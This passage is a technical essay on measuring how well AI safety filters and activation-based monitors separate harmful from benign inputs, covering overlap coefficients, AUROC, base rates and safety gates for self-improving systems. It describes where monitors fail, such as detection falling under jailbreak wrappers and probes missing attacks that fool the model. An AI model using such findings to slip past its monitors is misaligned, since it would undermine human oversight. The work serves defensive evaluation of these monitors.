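Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, used F1 to compare commercial filters, open models and prompted chatbots. (They work for Enkrypt AI, whose own filters were in the comparison.) Their result tables give only F1 and the time each filter takes. The F1 is a weighted one, which averages the scores for the harmful and benign classes according to how many examples each has. If a test set contains only one class, the weighted F1 depends on a single rate. For a set of benign prompts it is

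$$\frac{2(1-\text{FPR})}{2-\text{FPR}}$$

and for a set of harmful prompts, the detection rate takes the place of $1-\text{FPR}$.

Microsoft's Azure filter scored 1.000 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 0.010 on SAGE, a set of attacks. If each set contains only one class, the filter flagged none of the harmless prompts and about 0.5% of the attacks. Its $1-J$ is then 0.995, which is consistent with almost any overlap. The filter's underlying scores might be useless for detecting these attacks, or its threshold might be far too high.

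The "no free lunch" of the title is the hypothesis that reducing the amount of harmful content a filter lets through must make the filter less useful or less convenient. For a fixed score this is nearly true by definition, because lowering the threshold can never reduce false positives. The hypothesis fails when the score itself improves. In the jailbreak tests of Waibl and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about as many attacks as Sonnet 4.5 (77.7% against 76.6%) and flagged far fewer benign prompts (14.4% against 25.6%).

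### Comparisons at the same false-positive rate

Filters with different thresholds are hard to compare, since any filter can catch more harmful content by flagging more items. One solution is to hold them all to the same limit on false positives. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) sets each model's threshold to the lowest value that flags at most 5% of safe items. Choosing and testing a threshold on the same items can overstate a model's performance, so the paper repeats the comparison, choosing thresholds on one group of conversations and testing them on another.

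Models that normally answer with a word need a numeric score before their overlap can be calculated, and evaluators derive it from the answer probabilities in different ways. Qwen3Guard can answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The strict score in *Iris Content Guard* adds the probabilities of "controversial" and "unsafe", while *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) counts only half the probability of "controversial". These two scores can rank the same texts differently, so one model can have two different overlaps.

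Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared filters with the chatbot's own refusals, which an operator has without adding a filter. They tested 38 "readers", methods that compute a harm score from a model's activations, on 15 open models. The test prompts were 1,712 harmful requests and 536 benign ones, most of them reworded to look like the opposite kind. For example, some harmful requests came with a respectable-sounding justification, and some benign ones contained violent words.

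At the median, the models refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the benign ones. For each model, the researchers then set every reader's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model had refused. These are the median results for some of the readers and for two filters that read only the text:

| Score | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, at the end of the user's request | 0.62 | 23% |
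| Linear probe, at the end of the user's request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural network that reads only the text | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply begins | 0.78 | 44% |

The last reader detected more harmful prompts than any of the others, even though three of them had a higher AUROC. Its detection rate limits the overlap to at most about 0.61, while its AUROC gives a looser limit of about 0.66. For Llama Guard 3, the AUROC gives the tighter limit, about 0.61, compared with about 0.65 from the detection rate. An evaluator who has both figures can use the lower limit.

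The last reader may not be a good safety check, because the activations just before the reply begins already reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues found that every reader that clearly outperformed the model's refusals was tracking the model's own decision, so it would tend to miss the attacks that fool the model. Part of the gain over refusals also came from undercounting them. A reply counted as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. When the researchers checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The models' true refusal rate was therefore higher than the measured 32%.

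For prompts with jailbreak wrappers, Mishra and colleagues also added the share of harmful prompts that Latent Guard missed to the share of benign prompts that it flagged. This sum, $1-J$, is an upper limit on the overlap. At the published threshold it was between 0.78 and 0.96 for every model, compared with 0.50 for Llama Guard 3.

A filter's detection rate at a strict false-positive limit is useful to an operator, but it gives only a loose upper bound on the overlap. In the running example, the true overlap is 0.317. A threshold with a false-positive rate of 5% catches 64% of harmful inputs, which shows only that the overlap is at most 0.41. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the upper bound is 0.86.

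### Refusal rates on real traffic

Public benchmarks can't cover every important filter. Waibl and colleagues left out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers because Anthropic runs them around its own models and doesn't offer them separately. For such filters, outsiders depend on the developer's figures, which often include the share of ordinary conversations that the filter refuses. One of these classifiers, for example, refused 0.1% of the WildChat conversations at the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues chose.

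If a share $\pi_1$ of the traffic is harmful, the refusal rate is

$$\pi_1\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi_1)\,\text{FPR}$$

A low refusal rate limits the false-positive rate. If at least 90% of the conversations are benign, a refusal rate of 0.1% means that the filter flags at most 0.11% of benign ones. But when harmful conversations are rare, the refusal rate gives almost no information about detection. A filter that never refused anything would have a perfect refusal rate of 0. The overlap between the benign and harmful score distributions could therefore be anywhere from near 0 to 1.

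Developers usually fill this gap with a second test on a collection of attacks. If a filter with this refusal rate caught 90% of them, $1-J$ would be about 0.10, but this would be an upper bound only on the overlap between ordinary conversations and that collection. Attacks from other people might get quite different scores.

### Losses to the threshold and losses to the score

A perfect filter would have a $J$ of 1. The shortfall of any real filter has two parts:

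$$1-J = \underbrace{(1-\text{OVL}-J)}_{\text{lost to the threshold}} + \underbrace{\text{OVL}}_{\text{lost to the score}}$$

Changing which scores the filter flags can recover only the loss due to the threshold. In the running example, a threshold of 2 gives a $J$ of 0.477, with a loss of 0.206 due to the threshold and 0.317 due to the score. Some operators deliberately accept a loss due to the threshold because they consider false positives worse than misses.

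An overlap figure would mainly add to the evaluations above by showing how much a better threshold could improve a filter. Llama-3.1-8B had a $1-J$ of 0.925 in Hu's test. If its scores had an overlap of 0.3, a better threshold would make it a decent filter, but if the overlap were 0.9, a better threshold would hardly help. The published rates don't distinguish these cases. There is some evidence that thresholds matter for other models in that test. Each model chose between option A, to flag the item, and option B, not to. When Hu swapped the letters, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B sometimes changed from mostly flagging too much to mostly flagging too little, or the reverse, although the question was the same.

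The AUROC can sometimes show that a classifier's loss of performance comes from its score and not only from its threshold. For the harmful-intent score that Luo and colleagues tested, the AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803 when they put the harmful requests inside jailbreak wrappers. The first value implies an overlap of at most 0.36. If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, the second implies an overlap of at least 0.39. In that case, the overlap increased, and no new threshold could fully reverse the loss.

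None of the four large comparisons by Waibl, Hu, Kuamr, Mishra and their colleagues reports the Weitzman overlap by name. The measure seems to be rare in filter evaluation generally, and *Beyond Pairwise* doesn't mention content moderation among the fields that use it. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes in words what the coefficient would measure. It plots the risk scores that a filter gave to inputs at five levels of danger and notes that most of the overlap is between neighbouring levels.

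*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) does separate the two kinds of loss, though with different definitions. It studies situational safety, where the danger depends on the scene. In one example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. The example pairs this question with two photographs, one showing a rail yard from above and the other taken from the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave the first scene an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the second 26.9%. It ranked them correctly but called both safe because both probabilities were below its 50% threshold.

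Across many such pairs, let $R$ be the share in which the model gives the unsafe scene the higher score, and let $A$ be its accuracy on single scenes. Let $A^*$ be the accuracy at the best single threshold. They split the difference between ranking and labelling into three parts:

$$R-A = \underbrace{(A^*-A)}_{\text{threshold}} + \underbrace{(\text{AUROC}-A^*)}_{\text{overlap}} + \underbrace{(R-\text{AUROC})}_{\text{within pairs}}$$

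With equal numbers of safe and unsafe scenes, $A = (1+J)/2$, so the threshold part is half the gain in $J$ that the best single threshold would bring.

The overlap part measures how much easier it is to choose the riskier of two scenes than to judge one scene alone. It is not the Weitzman overlap and can't replace it, because it is 0 both for a perfect score, where the AUROC and $A^*$ are both 1, and for a useless one, where both are 0.5. For two bell curves of equal spread, it stays at about 8 percentage points as the AUROC rises from 0.77 to 0.90.

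The difference matters for one of their results. On 600 pairs from the benchmark MSSBench, they tested two small models and the average of the two models' scores. Converting their accuracies into $J$ gives:

| Score | $J$ | Lost to the threshold | $1-J$ at the best threshold | Their "overlap part" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.396 | 0.184 | 0.420 | 6.9 points |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 0.456 | 0.126 | 0.418 | 6.9 points |
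| Average of both | 0.646 | 0.018 | 0.336 | 6.5 points |

Barrios and Barrios conclude that averaging removes the threshold part and leaves the overlap part. By their definition that is right. But the fourth column estimates the Weitzman overlap, if one threshold is the best rule, and averaging reduced it by about a fifth. The averaged score really does separate safe scenes from unsafe ones better on this benchmark. (They found no clear gain over the better of the two models when they averaged across three benchmarks and allowed for having picked the pair.)

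A benchmark can also make scenes easier to separate than they should be. In MSSBench, the unsafe photographs tend to be larger files from the web. Classifying images only by whether their longest side was over 640 pixels got 82.3% of labels right, which matched or beat six of the seven commercial models in the audit. The overlap between the safe and unsafe distributions of image size is therefore at most 0.35. The two small models don't seem to have relied on image size, since their AUROCs barely changed when Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same size.

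A good score is useful only if the model acts on it. Qwen3.5-2B's scores put 92% of 150 pairs of these questions in the right order. But when it answered the same pairs without any safety instruction, it warned of a risk in 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones.

The within-pair part comes from comparing related scenes. Photographs of kitchens might score higher than photographs of streets regardless of danger, which hides the difference between a safe kitchen and a dangerous one. The benchmark VSCBench has three safe and three unsafe photographs for each question, and Barrios and Barrios used the average score of those six as the question's threshold. Mean accuracy across 14 models was 77.2%, compared with 70.0% for the best threshold shared by all questions. The rule can beat the shared threshold because it uses six scores to classify each photograph instead of one. However,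 it needs both safe and unsafe photographs for each question, because it would label some photographs unsafe even if all six were safe.

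## Why one overlap figure says little when harm is rare

Suppose that only one input in 1,000 is harmful. Flagging inputs with a given score then reduces errors only if the likelihood ratio at that score is above 999, which in the running example means a score above 4.45. Out of a million inputs, a filter with this threshold flags about 7 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 4 of the 999,000 benign ones. Its error rate is 0.0997%, barely below the 0.1% error rate of flagging nothing.

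An operator who wants to catch more has to lower the threshold, which reduces precision:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Harmful inputs flagged | Benign inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.45 | 0.0004% | 7 | 4 | 63% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 138 | 999 | 12% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 372 | 9,990 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 841 | 158,500 | 0.5% |

The last row has the threshold that is best when the groups are equally common. The overlap is 0.317 in every row.

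Precision is easiest to work out as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}\cdot\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}$$

When one input in 1,000 is harmful, the detection rate must be 999 times the false-positive rate for half of the flags to be correct. Even a filter that catches every harmful input would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

Published false-positive rates are often much higher. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports an average below 1.5% for HERALD, a moderator that tracks a language model's activations from layer to layer. The version built on Llama averaged 1.2%, so its precision at this base rate would be 7.7% even if it caught every harmful prompt. That average includes code and maths tests on which it flagged nothing. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it flagged 5.3%, which would limit its precision to 1.9%. In *What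 Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a set of policy violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable actions. If one action in 1,000 were a violation, about one flag in 107 would be correct.

Some evaluators choose a threshold without considering the base rate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) picks the threshold with the highest Youden's $J$ and tests its classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. In the running example, this method gives the threshold of 1 and a precision of 0.5%. The paper's more cautious alternative is to set the threshold at the lowest harmful score, so that the filter catches every known harmful text. The lowest of 100 harmful scores in the running example would typically be about −0.5, and a filter with that threshold would flag about 70% of benign inputs.

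Low precision may be acceptable if a flag only sends the text to a stronger classifier. With 27 false alarms for each catch, 3.6% of the texts that reach the stronger classifier are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all texts. An operator may also accept low precision if misses are bad enough, but a miss would have to be 999 times as bad as a false positive to fully offset the 0.1% base rate.

### Three filters with the same overlap

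Two more filters, E and F, have the same overlap as the running example but behave very differently when harm is rare.

Filter E gives 68.3% of harmful inputs scores that no benign input gets. The other 31.7% have the same score distribution as benign inputs. The smaller of the two densities is therefore $0.317 f_0$ at scores that benign inputs get and 0 elsewhere, so the overlap is 0.317. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter can flag every input with a score unique to harmful inputs and 1% of the other inputs, which catches $0.683 + 0.317\times 0.01$, or about 69%, of harmful inputs.

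Filter F reverses the roles of the two groups. Under it, 68.3% of benign inputs get scores that no harmful input gets, and the rest have the same score distribution as harmful inputs. The likelihood ratio is at most $1/0.317 = 3.15$, so the detection rate is at most 3.15 times the false-positive rate.

| | Running example | Filter E | Filter F |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVL | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
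| Detection at a 1% false-positive rate | 37% | 69% | 3.2% |
| Detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 14% | 68% | 0.3% |
| Smallest error, one input in 1,000 harmful | 0.0997% | 0.0317% | 0.1% |

The AUROC doesn't help either. It is the same for E and F, and it is higher for the running example than for E, even though E catches nearly twice as many harmful inputs at a false-positive rate of 1%.

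With an overlap of 0.317, the best detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% can be anywhere from 3.2% to 69.3%, and these examples nearly cover that range. The upper end follows from the fact that $J$ cannot exceed $1-\text{OVL}$, and filter F is at the lower end. Detection at such a low false-positive rate depends on how many harmful inputs have scores that benign inputs almost never get, which the overlap doesn't measure.

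### The hockey-stick divergence

Total variation distance treats a percentage point of false positives as exactly as important as a percentage point of detection. The hockey-stick divergence replaces this equal weighting with any weight $\gamma$:

$$H_\gamma = \max_A \{P_1(A)-\gamma P_0(A)\} = \int \max\{f_1(s)-\gamma f_0(s),\,0\}\,ds$$

The name comes from the graph of $\max\{t-\gamma, 0\}$, which is flat up to $\gamma$ and then rises in a straight line. The best set $A$ contains every score with a likelihood ratio above $\gamma$, by the same argument as for total variation distance. When $\gamma = 1$, the divergence is the total variation distance, so $H_1 = 1-\text{OVL}$.

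The weight that matters to an operator depends on the base rate. Compared with never flagging, a rule that flags $A$ removes errors on a share $\pi_1P_1(A)$ of inputs and adds errors on a share $\pi_0P_0(A)$. The largest possible net reduction is $\pi_1H_\gamma$ with $\gamma = \pi_0/\pi_1$, a relation that Sason (2018) gives in *On f-Divergences*. If harm is no more common than benign use,

$$\text{Bayes error} = \pi_1(1-H_{\pi_0/\pi_1})$$

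With one harmful input in 1,000, $\gamma$ is 999. If the two mistakes have different costs, multiplying $\gamma$ by $c_F/c_M$ takes them into account.

Researchers in differential privacy use the same divergence to measure how much a published result could reveal about one person. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a formula for two bell curves of equal spread. For means two standard deviations apart, it becomes

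$$H_\gamma = \Phi\!\left(1-\frac{\ln\gamma}{2}\right)-\gamma\,\Phi\!\left(-1-\frac{\ln\gamma}{2}\right)$$

| $\gamma$ | Running example | Filter E | Filter F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 0.283 | 0.683 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.683 | 0 |
| 999 | 0.003 | 0.683 | 0 |

The three filters are identical in the first row, which is the only one that the overlap determines. For larger weights it gives only a limit. An inequality in *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) amounts to

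$$H_\gamma \ge \max\{1-\gamma\cdot\text{OVL},\,0\}$$

and filter F meets this limit exactly. With an overlap of 0.317, the limit reaches 0 at a $\gamma$ of 3.15, which corresponds to a base rate of 24%. If harm is any rarer than that and both mistakes are equally bad, an overlap of 0.317 no longer guarantees that the filter is more accurate than flagging nothing.

All the values of $H_\gamma$ together give the whole of the best possible ROC curve. Let $R(u)$ be the highest detection rate available at a false-positive rate of $u$. No rule has a $P_1-\gamma P_0$ above $H_\gamma$, so

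$$R(u) \le \gamma u + H_\gamma$$

On the ROC plot, the right-hand side is a straight line with slope $\gamma$. *Symmetric Splendor* (2024) suggests picturing a line with this slope that starts high above the curve and moves down until it touches. The height at which it then crosses the vertical axis is $H_\gamma$. Since the best ROC curve is concave, each point between its ends has a line that touches the curve there and never goes below it. For every $u$ between 0 and 1, therefore,

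$$R(u) = \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\{\gamma u+H_\gamma\}$$

Mullhaupt and Peng (2025) prove the equivalent result in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, plotting the miss rate instead of the detection rate. Conversely, the curve determines every $H_\gamma$, as *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) explains.

In the running example, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the line for $\gamma=1$ limits detection to 69.3%. The line for $\gamma=10$ lowers the limit to 38.3%, and the line for $\gamma=14.2$, the likelihood ratio at the threshold for that rate, gives the true value of 37.2%. A published overlap provides only the line for $\gamma=1$, and *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) warns that keeping only some of these lines generally loses information about the curve.

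### Detection at low false-positive rates

Real classifiers with similar summary figures can perform quite differently at a low false-positive rate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compares two probes that use the same activations from a small Qwen model but weight them differently. Their AUROCs were 0.975 and 0.988, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first caught 65% of harmful prompts and the second caught 83%.

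That difference is about what bell curves would produce. The last column below gives the detection rate for two bell curves of equal spread with the same AUROC as each classifier:

| Classifier | AUROC | Detection at a 1% false-positive rate | Bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen probe, difference between group means | 0.975 | 65.4% | 67% |
| Qwen probe, weights tuned for AUROC | 0.988 | 83.4% | 81% |
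| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% | 89% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% | 44% |
| Gemma probe moved to another version | 0.922 | 17.5% | 37% |

ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter filter from Google, did much worse than its AUROC would suggest. So did the probe in the last row, which scored prompts by applying weights from the base version of Gemma 3 to the chat version's activations. Moving from the base version to the chat version reduced its AUROC by only 0.057 but cut its detection rate from 75% to 17.5%. The probe's AUROC is almost the same as the running example's, but it caught less than half as many harmful inputs at this false-positive rate.

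The measured rates are rough because only seven or eight of the 750 benign prompts score above a threshold set to flag 1% of them. The 95% confidence intervals for the two Qwen probes, 55–74% and 71–89%, overlap slightly.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, use a less noisy measure for probes that look for chemical and biological misuse. Their log-scale AUROC is the area under the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, with the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale. Dividing by the width of that range turns it into an average detection rate:

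$$\frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1} R(u)\,\frac{du}{u}$$

The log-scale AUROC gives false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as those from 1% to 10%. In the ordinary AUROC, the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up less than 1% of the horizontal axis. The log-scale AUROC is 0.40 for the running example, 0.69 for filter E and 0.07 for filter F, so it distinguishes them.

He and colleagues wanted to reduce false alarms in benign scientific conversations. An earlier design from Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini scores a conversation by its single most suspicious stretch of text, so a few alarming terms can give a biologist's harmless question a high score. Their new probe averages the eight most suspicious stretches, and its training also penalizes isolated spikes in benign conversations. On two biology tests with a Llama model, the average AUROC was 95.8% for the earlier design and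 98.2% for the new one. On the logarithmic scale, the averages were 56% and 82%.

The measure's range is still a choice. It excludes false-positive rates below 0.1%, and Anthropic has set at least one filter to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe's performance also depends on the kind of benign text it is tested against. The new probe's log-scale AUROC was 99.9% against science exam questions but 68% against harmless chemistry questions from real chatbot users.

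### Scrivens's bound for self-improving systems

A system that makes many decisions under a fixed limit on total mistakes needs a tiny error rate per decision, so the tails can matter even when harm isn't rare. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, and a gate that accepts or rejects each change. Let $T$ be the share of safe changes the gate accepts, and $\delta$ the share of unsafe changes it accepts. The gate works like a filter that detects safe changes, with detection rate $T$ and false-positive rate $\delta$.

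Suppose the gate measures some features of each change, with density $p_+$ for safe changes and $p_-$ for unsafe ones, and accepts those in a set $A$. For any $\alpha$ greater than 1, Hölder's inequality (a generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

$$T = \int_A \frac{p_+}{p_-}\,p_- \;\le\; \left(\int \left(\frac{p_+}{p_-}\right)^{\alpha} p_-\right)^{1/\alpha}\left(\int_A p_-\right)^{1-1/\alpha}$$

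The last integral is $\delta$. The other one is the basis of the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that gives extra weight to places where the likelihood ratio is high:

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\int\left(\frac{p_+}{p_-}\right)^{\alpha}p_-$$

Substituting this in gives the bound

$$T \le C\,\delta^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha}, \qquad C = e^{\beta D_\alpha}$$

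The same inequality limits the detection rate of a content filter. In the running example, with $\alpha = 1.5$, it caps detection at 59% when the false-positive rate is 1%, and at 27% when the rate is 0.1%. The actual detection rates are 37% and 14%.

Scrivens then considers a million steps in which the values of $\delta$ may add up to at most 1. Because the ROC curve is concave, it is best to use the same $\delta$ at each step, one in a million. If the features follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, the gate can accept at most 0.0087% of safe changes, or 87 changes if all million are safe. A gate that could prove half of those changes safe would accept 500,000.

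A second result is that if $\delta$ at step $n$ is at most a constant times $1/n^p$, with $p$ greater than 1, the expected number of useful changes stays finite however long the system runs. A finite total risk alone doesn't guarantee this. If $\delta$ falls as slowly as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, the best classifier may be able to keep accepting useful changes forever.

The theorem assumes that parameters vary continuously and that the two distributions stay the same from step to step. It also needs a finite Rényi divergence, a much stronger condition than overlap. If some safe changes have features that unsafe changes never have, the divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. A gate whose scores followed the pattern of filter E could accept 683,000 of a million safe changes and no unsafe ones. With two bell curves with the same overlap of 0.317, the limit would be about 2,950. These two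 cases show that the tails are responsible for the limit, which Scrivens attributes to distribution overlap.

The proposed alternative to a classifier relies on such a region. It accepts any change that keeps the parameters within a distance $m/L$ of a version known to be safe, where $m$ is that version's safety margin and $L$ limits how fast behaviour can change as the parameters move. If both numbers are right, no unsafe change lies within that distance, which is why the rule escapes the bound. It is still a yes-or-no rule about the parameters, so a classifier with access to the same parameters could in principle learn it.

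Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifiers on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All 18 failed, but the standard was very strict, because any gate that keeps accepting a constant share of unsafe changes fails. On artificial data with the safe and unsafe means two standard deviations apart, the best classifier also failed, accepting 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones.

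The experiments also weaken the comparison between 87 and 500,000. Scrivens reports that the distance rule accepts about half of changes roughly 30 times smaller than those the classifiers received. For changes as large as the classifiers received, it accepted none in 200 steps, and its estimated acceptance rate was below one in a million. In one run with the smaller changes, the rule accepted all 500 and none was unsafe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well.

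A test on a language model with 7.6 billion parameters had to use an estimate of $L$, because nobody had calculated a proven value at that scale. The rule accepted 151 of 200 training steps. Of the 49 full safety checks made during training, 20 failed, and the finished model also failed.

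## Estimating overlap from a limited sample

We know the overlap in the running example is 0.317 because we chose both bell curves. Someone evaluating a real filter has only a few hundred or a few thousand scores from each group and has to estimate the overlap from them. Several methods exist, and all of them can give an estimate that is too high or too low.

### Fitting two normal curves

The simplest method is to assume a shape for the curves. Eidous and Alsheyyab (2026), in *A Simpson–Based Estimation Approach for the Overlapping Coefficient*, assume that each group's scores are normal. They fit a normal curve to each sample using its mean and standard deviation, then numerically calculate the area under whichever curve is lowest at each score. They prove that the estimate approaches the true overlap as the samples grow, and note that the proof extends to other smooth families of curves.

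If the assumption is right, this method works well with little data. In the running example, with 200 scores per group and the same standard deviation for both curves, about 95% of estimates fall within 0.06 of the true overlap.

If the method assumes that each class's scores are normally distributed and they aren't, more data doesn't correct the error. Suppose that benign scores have mean 0, that half of the harmful requests are plainly worded and have mean 3, and that the other half are in code and have mean −3. All three groups are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The true overlap between benign and harmful scores is 0.19. But the harmful scores as a whole have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.16, so the normal curve fitted to them peaks at 0, the same place as the benign curve. The method therefore gives an overlap of 0.50, however large the sample.

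### Histograms

A histogram assumes much less. The evaluator divides the scores into bins and adds up the smaller shares, as Schmid did with income classes.

Wide bins, like wide income classes, make the overlap look too large. In the running example, bins 2 wide with edges at even numbers give an overlap of 0.523, even with an unlimited sample. Moving the edges to odd numbers gives the correct 0.317, because one edge then falls on the crossing point at 1.

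Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Suppose that benign and harmful scores have the same distribution, so the true overlap is 1, and that the evaluator has $n$ scores from each group and $K$ equally likely bins. By chance, the two sample shares in a bin will differ, and the standard deviation of this difference is about $\sqrt{2/(Kn)}$. The average size of a normal variable with mean 0 is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Half the total difference over all the bins is therefore about

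$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot K\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{Kn}} = \sqrt{\frac{K}{\pi n}}$$

If a score has the same distribution for harmful and harmless content, the true overlap is 1. With 200 scores per group and 50 bins, the estimated overlap is about 0.72, a shortfall of 0.28, so a useless score looks like a mediocre filter. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many scores.

Devroye and Gyorfi (2002) prove in *Distribution and Density Estimation* that, as the sample grows, a histogram converges to the true density, whatever that density is, provided that the bins keep getting narrower and their number in any fixed range grows more slowly than the sample. An evaluator can't use this theorem to work out how close a histogram of 200 scores is to the true density.

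### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate avoids the choice of bin edges. It places a small bell curve on each score in the sample and averages the curves. The bandwidth is the standard deviation of each curve.

With a large sample, the result is the density of the score plus random noise whose standard deviation is the bandwidth. Adding the same kind of noise to both groups is a form of processing, so it can't lower the overlap. In the running example, a bandwidth of 0.5 raises the variance of each curve from 1 to 1.25, and the overlap becomes

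$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25}}\right) = 0.371$$

A common rule of thumb would choose a bandwidth of about 0.48 for 50 scores and 0.37 for 200.

Random bumps in the sample lower a kernel estimate of the overlap, as they do a histogram estimate. *Beyond Pairwise* uses kernel estimates to find the overlap of three groups. In one simulation with normal curves, the true overlap was 0.860, but the estimate averaged about 0.76 with 50 scores per group and 0.79 with groups of 50, 100 and 150.

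The paper concludes that its estimators are less reliable when the overlap is small, because the typical error was about 14% of the true value at an overlap of 0.860 and as much as 42% at 0.074. In absolute terms, however, these errors are about 0.12 and 0.03, so the estimates were closer to the true value at the smaller overlap. Absolute error matters more for a filter, since the Bayes error at equal base rates is half the overlap.

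An evaluator can also convert probabilities to log-odds before smoothing. Many filters report probabilities that bunch up near 0 and 1, where a fixed bandwidth blurs them badly. The conversion leaves the true overlap unchanged, as does any strictly increasing change of scale. Devroye and Gyorfi also recommend changing the scale for densities that are hard to estimate on their original one.

### Counting with a fixed number of cuts

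Komaba and colleagues use cuts, which need neither bins nor a bandwidth. The evaluator chooses the number of cuts, tries every placement between the scores in the sample, and keeps the smallest total. Komaba and colleagues prove that the estimate with $N$ cuts converges to the true overlap if the two densities are continuous, meet at only finitely many points and cross $N$ times.

With too few cuts, the estimate stays too high even with unlimited data, as in the earlier example with harmful scores in both tails. But each extra cut makes it easier to fit noise, which lowers the estimate. With as many cuts as scores, an evaluator could put every score in its own interval and get an estimated overlap of 0.

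This is roughly what each method reports, on average, when the two groups have the same normal distribution and the evaluator has 200 scores from each:

| Method | Average estimate (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| Two normal curves of equal spread | 0.97 |
| Kernel estimate, rule-of-thumb bandwidth | 0.93 |
| One cut | 0.92 |
| Two cuts | 0.88 |
| Histogram with 10 bins | 0.88 |
| Histogram with 50 bins | 0.72 |
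| Histogram with 200 bins | 0.48 |

The methods near the top do better because they assume more about the curves. A published overlap therefore needs the method and sample size next to it. An evaluator can also shuffle the labels and repeat the calculation. The true overlap of the shuffled groups is 1, so the amount by which the estimate falls below 1 shows how much apparent separation the method produces from noise.

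### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

Histograms and kernel estimates become unreliable when each input is a long list of numbers, such as a language model's activations. An alternative is to train a classifier on some of the inputs and count its mistakes on the rest. If the harmful and harmless groups are the same size, the overlap is at most twice the classifier's true error rate.

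Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use this to measure how closely synthetic data resembles real data. They compared their classifier with other methods on pairs of normal distributions, for which they could calculate TV accurately. These are the average errors in the estimated TV:

| Method | 2 numbers per input | 12 numbers per input |
|---|---|---|
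| Trained classifier | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Fitted normal distributions | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.008 | 0.202 |
| Nearest-neighbour ratio | 0.013 | 0.246 |

The classifier had an advantage here because Tao and colleagues gave it the numbers, their squares and their products as features, and the best rule for two normal distributions depends only on these.

They also prove that the estimate gets more accurate as the two distributions move apart, which fits the simulations in *Beyond Pairwise*. Their theorem covers only the gap between the trained classifier and the best possible one. Measuring the classifier's error rate on a finite test set adds uncertainty. With 200 test inputs per group and an error rate of 16%, the estimated overlap has a margin of error of about ±0.07.

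The test inputs must be different from the training inputs. In Turgeman and Tirer's bell-curve model from earlier, each input has 1,000 numbers, each group has 100 training examples, and the true overlap is 0.317. Their classifier gets 34.2% of new inputs wrong, which suggests an overlap of 0.68. But a linear probe has 1,000 weights to adjust and only 200 training examples to fit, so it can separate the two groups of training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. An evaluator who used the probe's scores on the training data would report an overlap of 0.

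The overlap estimate of 0 is the worse mistake because it is false, while 0.68 is a poor estimate but still a correct upper limit.

### Proving that the groups differ

Held-out results can prove, to any chosen level of confidence, that the overlap is below some value. Näf, Michel and Meinshausen (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, show how. They look for a number calculated from the data that exceeds the true TV at most 5% of the time. The simplest version uses one threshold, chosen before looking at the test data, and subtracts a margin for chance from Youden's $J$:

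$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}+\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

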